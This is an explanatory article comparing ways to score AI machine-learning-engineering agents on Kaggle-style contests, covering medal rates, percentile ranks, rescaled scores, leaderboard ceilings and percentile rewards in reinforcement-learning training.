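The choice of measure matters more in training than in reporting. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, there is no basis for favoring any of them.

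Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a contest with 1,000 teams, and its places range from 400th to 900th. If a medal earns 1 and anything else earns 0, all eight rewards are 0. With HumanRank, the percentile Qiang and colleagues use as the reward in MLE-Dojo, the rewards range from 0.1 to 0.6, so the training program can favour whatever the better attempts did. Researchers call such a reward dense because it gives useful information after most attempts.

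A medal reward is informative only when some attempts win a medal and others don't. If each attempt has a 2% chance of a medal, about 85% of groups of eight attempts will contain none. The same problem occurs at a 98% chance, where every attempt wins a medal in about 85% of groups.

MLE-Dojo also gives a reward at each step of an attempt, so a model can get credit for a promising early submission even if a later change makes the submission worse. Qiang and colleagues set aside 150 contests for training and 50 for evaluation, and chose contests that many people had completed. They wanted representative tasks, but large fields also suit a percentile reward, because overtaking one team changes the percentile by a smaller amount.

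One flaw of a percentile reward is that its size depends on where the human scores lie. In a contest on rewriting English text as a person would say it aloud, Ko and colleagues found that an accuracy of 0.964 ranks at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th, so an improvement of 0.026 raises the reward by 41 percentile points. The reward also stops rising once an agent has beaten everyone, though a medal reward stops even earlier. AIRA2 came first in all three of its runs in eight of the 30 contests, so a percentile could not guide further training on those.

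### Medal rates from 2024 to 2026

The best medal rate on the full set of 75 contests rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 76.0% in 2026. The higher figure comes from *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system built mainly at Google. The system keeps a list of problems that may be limiting its score and runs experiments to find out which ones matter. The table compares it with AIDE and some of the other agents that Chen and colleagues list.

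| Agent | Language model | Hours per contest | Medal rate | Gold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 16.9% | 9.4% |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 56.4% | 19.6% |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 | 62.7% | 33.8% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12 | 65.3% | 34.7% |
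| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 | 70.7% | 24.0% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 48 | 76.0% | 25.3% |

The agents used different hardware and time limits, and Chen and colleagues caution that the list is not a controlled comparison. With the standard 24 hours, Pro² Agent's medal rate was 70.7%, which is fairer to compare with AIDE's 16.9%. Pro² Agent also searches the web and academic papers, so its results depend partly on techniques that people published after many of the contests had closed. Such differences are still unlikely to account for most of a fourfold rise. When Chan and colleagues gave AIDE about four times as long with GPT-4o, its medal rate rose by only three percentage points.

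Differences among the leading agents are much less certain. Pro² Agent ran once per contest at each time limit and won 53 medals (70.7%) in 24 hours and 57 in 48 hours, a difference that could be luck. Two other agents, AIBuildAI-2 and ScienceFlow, reached 70.7% and 70.2%.

As medal rates rise, fewer contests separate the best agents, because a contest in which they all win medals adds the same amount to every score. Agents can already win bronze easily in many of the simpler contests. On MLE-bench Lite, Pro² Agent's first complete solution was good enough for a medal in 57.6% of runs, before the agent had used any scores to improve it.

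Medal counts and percentiles both now depend heavily on a small number of hard contests. Agents are still far from a medal in most of the contests where they have not won one. In its 48-hour runs, Pro² Agent missed a medal in 18 contests and did not beat the human median in 12 of those. Percentiles can show progress in those 12 contests long before the first medal, but they have little room left to rise in the others. AIRA2's mean percentile of 81.5 is 18.5 points short of a perfect score, and its seven worst contests account for about 16 of those points.

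Agents still have plenty of room to improve on gold medals, and ranking them by golds gives a different order from ranking them by all medals. MARS+ won gold in 33.8% of its attempts, compared with 25.3% for Pro² Agent with 48 hours, although MARS+ had an overall medal rate 13 points lower. A pass-or-fail measure is most useful when agents pass in some contests and fail in many others. Ko and colleagues' agents, which ran on a small language model, won no golds in 12 of 17 contests, so gold was too hard to be an informative cut-off for them. For the strongest agents of 2026, gold has become more useful than bronze, provided there are enough runs to reduce the noise.

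## Percentiles compared with raw and rescaled scores

An agent moves up one place when it overtakes a team, however small the difference between their scores. A percentile rank, like a medal, therefore doesn't show how large the differences are. Raw scores do, and rescaled scores are meant to do so while putting every contest on a common scale.

In the contest on English text normalisation (rewriting text as a person would say it aloud), Ko and colleagues found that a gain in accuracy of only 0.026 raised the percentile rank by 41 points. That gain cuts the number of mistakes from 36 to 10 in every 1,000 items of text, which a listener would notice, so the jump in rank reflects the improvement better than the two accuracies do. In other contests, a large jump in rank can come from a difference that nobody would notice.

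### Crowded and spread-out leaderboards

*MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores at the human median and at each medal cut-off for 21 of the 22 contests in MLE-bench Lite. These four scores show how close together the results are in the upper half of each leaderboard.

| Contest | Metric | Median | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | AUC, higher is better | 0.9808 | 0.9864 | 0.9867 | 0.9874 |
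| Tabular data, December 2021 | Accuracy, higher is better | 0.9534 | 0.9566 | 0.9566 | 0.9566 |
| English text normalisation | Accuracy, higher is better | 0.9904 | 0.9904 | 0.9914 | 0.9972 |
| Requests for free pizza | AUC, higher is better | 0.5996 | 0.6921 | 0.7648 | 0.9791 |
| New York taxi fares | Error in dollars, lower is better | 3.5974 | 2.9237 | 2.8819 | 2.8338 |
| Dog breeds | Log loss, lower is better | 0.4721 | 0.0460 | 0.0054 | 0.0005 |

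Scores on the toxic-comments leaderboard are very close together. They are measured by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The bronze and gold cut-offs are only 0.0010 apart, or one more correctly ordered pair in every 1,000. That difference separates 453rd place from 19th among 4,539 teams, and the 90th percentile from above the 99th.

In the dog-breeds contest, the scores are far apart. The median entrant's log loss corresponds to a typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) of 62% on the right answer, compared with 95.5% at the bronze cut-off and 99.95% at the gold cut-off. Moving from the median to bronze adds 40 percentile points in both contests, but it takes a much better model for dog breeds and only a slightly better one for toxic comments.

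A single leaderboard can be crowded in one part and sparse in another. As Tan and colleagues' system revised its solution to one of Kaggle's playground contests, a late rise in score from 0.87862 to 0.87898 moved it from 123rd place to 18th and from the 93.6th percentile to the 99.1st. A few revisions earlier, a drop of almost the same size had lowered it by only 38 places. In a contest from July 2021, five successive versions of the system's solution had errors ranging from 0.2478 to 0.2506, and all five ranked 880th because no team had a score in between. Tan and colleagues conclude that their percentile is not "a calibrated effect size", meaning it does not measure how much better the predictions are.

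### When a small gain matters

Whether a small raw gain is useful depends on how people use the predictions. In the taxi contest, the typical error at the gold cut-off is nine cents lower than at the bronze cut-off. That difference equals about nine percentile points, but a passenger who wants a rough idea of the fare would not care about it. The median entrant's error is 67 cents higher than at the bronze cut-off, which is easier to notice on a short ride.

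Small gains in accuracy often matter more when accuracy is already high, because they can remove a large share of the remaining mistakes. In English text normalisation, going from the median of 0.9904 to the gold cut-off of 0.9972 removes about 70% of the mistakes. Someone who has to correct the output by hand would save most of that work. The same gain of 0.0068, starting from an accuracy of 0.60, would remove less than 2% of the mistakes.

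A gain can also be too small to distinguish from luck. In the December 2021 contest, the bronze, silver and gold cut-offs all round to 0.9566, so more than 100 teams had scores within about 0.0001 of one another. Even with a million test rows, an accuracy at this level varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.0002. An agent that replays the contest on a new test set could therefore finish at the 90th percentile or the 99th with the same model. The 38 places that Tan and colleagues' system lost came from a revision that had improved its score on its own validation data, so changes of that size are probably partly luck.

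An evaluator can check for this by recalculating the percentile with the agent's score one standard error higher and one standard error lower. If the percentile hardly changes, the leaderboard is sparse around that score. If it changes by ten points, readers need to see the range as well as the single percentile.

### Four ways to rescale a score

The 74 Kaggle contests in Jing, Huang and colleagues' *DSBench* (2024) use 18 metrics, so an average of their raw scores would be meaningless. Researchers who want an average without ranks therefore rescale each raw score between two fixed points. In the table, s is the agent's score.

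| Scale | Formula | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Worst human to best human | (s − worst) / (best − worst) | MLE-Ideator |
| Baseline to best human | (s − baseline) / (best − baseline) | DSBench |
| Baseline to perfect score | (s − baseline) / (perfect − baseline) | IDA-Bench |
| Gain as a share of the metric's full range | (s − baseline) / (highest possible − lowest possible) | FML-bench |

The first three formulas work whether higher or lower scores are better, because the signs in the numerator and denominator change together. The last formula needs its numerator reversed when lower scores are better.

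MLE-Ideator is a system in which one language model writes code and another suggests ideas. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, tested it on 51 contests from MLE-bench. They rescaled scores so that the worst human score was 0 and the best was 100. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 in both roles, the system averaged 58.5, compared with 50.6 for the same model working alone. These averages leave out failed runs unless all three runs on a contest fail, so they are not comparable with averages that count every failure as zero.

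Jing and colleagues measure scores from a baseline solution instead of the worst human entry, and call their measure the relative performance gap. The best agent they tested averaged 34.74%, so it closed about a third of the distance between the baseline and the best score.

Raw and rescaled scores need no human leaderboard. *IDA-Bench* (2025), which tests how well AI models analyse data with guidance, mainly reports whether a model matches a baseline. It adds a rescaled score because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how far the model is from the baseline. A score of 0.5 means the model closed half the gap between the baseline and a perfect result.

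*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the improvement by the full range of the metric, such as 0 to 1 for accuracy. Suppose one agent raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60 and another raises it from 0.95 to 0.99. On this scale, the first agent improves more, by 0.10 compared with 0.04. On IDA-Bench's scale, the second improves more, by 0.80 compared with 0.20, because it removes four-fifths of the remaining mistakes.

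Many of these measures also replace negative results with zero, which raises the average. An agent that closes 40% of the gap in one contest and falls below the baseline by the same amount in another has a true average of zero, but its reported average is 20%. Even an agent that makes no real difference can get a positive average, because its unlucky results become zero and no longer offset its lucky ones. Zhang, Jing, Zou and their colleagues all replace negative results with zero.

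### How one terrible entry changes the scale

The worst human score is a poor end point when a metric has no natural limit. With log loss, for example, the penalty is infinite if a model gives the right answer a probability of zero. Grading programs often avoid this by replacing zero with 10⁻¹⁵, which gives a penalty of about 34.5. A person who accidentally reverses the labels on a yes-or-no problem, and gives every wrong answer a probability of 100%, will score about 34.5 overall.

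Suppose that happens in a contest where the best log loss is 0.05 and the median is 0.30. On the scale from worst to best human, the median entrant gets

(34.5 − 0.30) / (34.5 − 0.05) = 0.993

The table shows other scores, and what they would be if the worst entry had a log loss of 2.0 instead. An entrant who gives both answers a probability of 50% every time gets a log loss of 0.69. The last column uses that log loss as the baseline and sets negative results to zero.

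| Log loss | Worst human is 34.5 | Worst human is 2.0 | Baseline is 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (best) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.10 | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.922 |
| 0.30 (median) | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.609 |
| 0.69 (guessing) | 0.981 | 0.672 | 0.000 |
| 2.00 | 0.943 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

One reversed submission file squeezes nearly everyone, including a person who guessed, into the top 2% of the rescaled range. It barely affects percentiles. With 1,000 teams, removing the worst one changes the percentile of an agent near the median by about 0.05 points.

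This also affects averages over many contests. In the example, an agent would have to lower its log loss by 2.7 to gain the 7.9 points that separate MLE-Ideator from its coding model alone, and no agent near the median can lower it that much. Such contests add almost the same amount to the average of every agent that makes a sensible submission, so differences between agents come mostly from other contests.

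A baseline is usually a better lower end point than the worst human score, as the last column shows. The median human score would also work, since a single bad entry hardly moves it. The choice of baseline also matters, because using a decent standard model with a log loss of 0.35 would lower the median entrant's score from 0.61 to 0.17.

Another advantage of percentiles is that they don't depend on how the host expresses the metric. Suppose the host had reported the typical probability given to the right answer instead of log loss. The order of the teams, and so every percentile, would stay the same. But the best score would become 0.951, the median 0.741 and the worst practically zero, so the median entrant's rescaled score would fall from 0.993 to 0.779. Partly for this reason, Zou and colleagues add a pairwise win rate to their results. It measures how often one agent beats another, so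 it stays the same under any change to the metric that keeps the order of the scores.

### How the best human score changes the scale

Rescaling against human scores uses only one or two scores from the leaderboard. Audran-Reiss and colleagues, who also use the worst and best human scores as end points, describe the result as independent of how human scores are distributed. The scores in between don't affect it, but they acknowledge in their comparison of measures that the end points are still human scores.

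A score rescaled from a baseline to the best human can be useful because it doesn't depend on the other competitors. If 1,000 beginners join a contest, they can raise an agent's percentile a great deal, but they won't change its rescaled score unless one of them outscores the best human.

The disadvantage of rescaling scores against the best human is that one exceptional entrant can lower everyone else's score. In the pizza contest, entrants predicted whether a stranger would grant a request for a free pizza. The entrant in 50th place scored 0.7648, and the one in 10th place scored 0.9791. That jump is surprisingly large for a problem that depends on strangers' generosity, and the leaders may have found a leak in the data. An agent that scored 0.7648 would be at the 89th percentile, but it would have closed at most 55% of the gap between random guessing (0.5) and the best human.

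The toxic-comments contest gives the opposite result. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared four ways for an agent to search for better solutions. All four averaged an AUC of 0.980, and the best human had 0.989. With guessing as the baseline, the agents closed 98% of the gap to the best human, and Juneja and colleagues call the task close to saturated. Yet 0.980 is slightly below the human median of 0.9808. The comparison with the leaderboard is rough because the agents' scores are on validation data. Still, a rescaled score of 98 and a percentile below 50 can both be correct, because most of the improvement over guessing was easy and more than half of the teams scored slightly higher than the agents.

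The number of entrants also affects the rescaled score. Suppose scores follow a normal curve, the baseline is the average entrant, and an agent is one standard deviation above it. If, as before, the best of 50 people is 2.2 standard deviations above average and the best of 1,000 is 3.2, the agent has closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and the best entrant in the smaller field but only 31% in the larger one. Its expected percentile is 84 in both.

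### The ceiling

Once an agent has beaten everyone, its percentile cannot rise and does not show how large its lead is. In the insult-detection contest, for example, Audran-Reiss and colleagues' agents outperformed the best human. The gold cut-off there was an AUC of 0.8332. If the best human score was 0.84, an agent that scored 0.85 and one that scored 0.95 would both be at the 100th percentile. Their raw scores would still differ, although a score of 1.0 may be impossible to reach because people disagree about what counts as an insult.

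Raw scores also have a ceiling in some contests. In the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading programming contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The system's percentile would be 100 whether the best human team had solved 11 problems or only six. The raw scores show that the system led by one problem, but not whether it could have solved harder problems than the contest included.

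At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best contestants reach the maximum score. Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that in July 2026 AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, achieved perfect scores on that year's problems. Seven of the 666 contestants also had perfect scores, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a news report in Ukrainian. An AI with a perfect score beat 659 people and tied with seven, so its percentile is 98.9, 99.5 or 100, depending on the rule for ties.

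In 2025 the olympiad could still separate AI systems from the best people, as models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores but fell short of the five contestants who had full marks. By 2026 neither percentiles nor raw scores could separate the leading AI systems from one another, because they all had full marks. InternetUA also reports that an investor, Deedy Das, gave the 2026 problems to four other AI models and that all of them scored 42 out of 42.

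Harder problems leave room for raw scores to measure progress beyond the best human. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes an Nvidia system that attempted the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27 and the gold cut-off was 361.12. The system's percentile is 100. Its raw score also shows that it led the best human by 37 points and was almost 65 points short of full marks. If a later system scored 580 on the same problems, its raw score would be higher but its percentile would still be 100.

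Raw scores are only comparable on the same problems. An earlier version of the system scored 502 on the 2025 problems, so its raw score appears to have risen by 33 points. But the gold cut-off fell from 438.3 to 361.12 between the two years, which suggests that the 2026 problems were harder. The system's lead over the gold cut-off grew from 64 points to 174. Even when an AI has beaten everyone, human results help readers judge how difficult a new set of problems was.

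A rescaled score can also rise above 1 if the researchers do not cap it. Juneja and colleagues rescale from a baseline to the best human result. In one version of their system, they retrain a small language model during the search on the results of its own experiments. It averaged 1.01 over 12 machine-learning tasks, which might suggest that it typically matches the best human. In fact, it beat the human result on only two of the 12. On a task about predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic, the baseline accuracy was 0.766, the human result was 0.830 and the system reached 0.998. Its rescaled score there is

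(0.998 − 0.766) / (0.830 − 0.766) = 3.6

Without that task, the average would be about 0.77. The passenger records have long been public, so the high accuracy may also be partly due to memorised answers. A percentile would have limited the effect of this result, because its ceiling keeps one extreme contest from dominating an average, though it also hides progress beyond the best human.

### Choosing a measure

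Audran-Reiss and colleagues compared five measures, including the percentile and the medal rate, against four requirements: a measure should not depend on human scores, and it should reward every improvement, count failed attempts, and reflect how hard it is to make the last improvements to a good solution. They found that none fully met all four requirements, and they recommend using several measures together.

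For a single contest, the raw score and the percentile complement each other, especially with two human scores for context. For example, a report might say that an agent had "a log loss of 0.30, against a human median of 0.30 and a best of 0.05, at the 50th percentile of 1,000 teams". Readers can then see how the agent ranked and how much room there was for improvement. They can also calculate most of the rescaled scores, which they could not do from a percentile alone.

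For an average over many contests, the percentile is usually safer than a score rescaled between the worst and best human results, because one bad entry can distort that scale. A score rescaled from a sensible baseline is a useful second figure. It is most informative when the agents have beaten nearly everyone and each contest's results are available to check for extreme values. The table compares these measures with the medal rate and ratings.

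| Measure | What it needs | What it is sensitive to | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | The true answers and the contest's metric | The difficulty of the problem and luck in the test set | How good are the predictions? |
| Percentile rank | The full leaderboard | Who entered, crowded scores and ties | What share of these people did the agent beat? |
| Worst human to best human | Two human scores | A single terrible or exceptional entry, and the form of the metric | Where does the agent fall between the worst and best human scores? |
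| Baseline to best human | A baseline and one human score | The choice of baseline and an unusually strong or weak best score | How much of the gap to the best human has the agent closed? |
| Theoretical limits | A baseline and the metric's limits | Limits that no model can reach, and metrics without a limit | How much of the possible improvement has the agent made? |
| Medal rate | The cut-off scores for medals | Small differences near a cut-off, and the number of teams | How often does the agent finish near the top? |
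| Rating | Results from many contests with some of the same entrants | The choice of contests and the rating method | How strong is the agent, given the opponents it met? |
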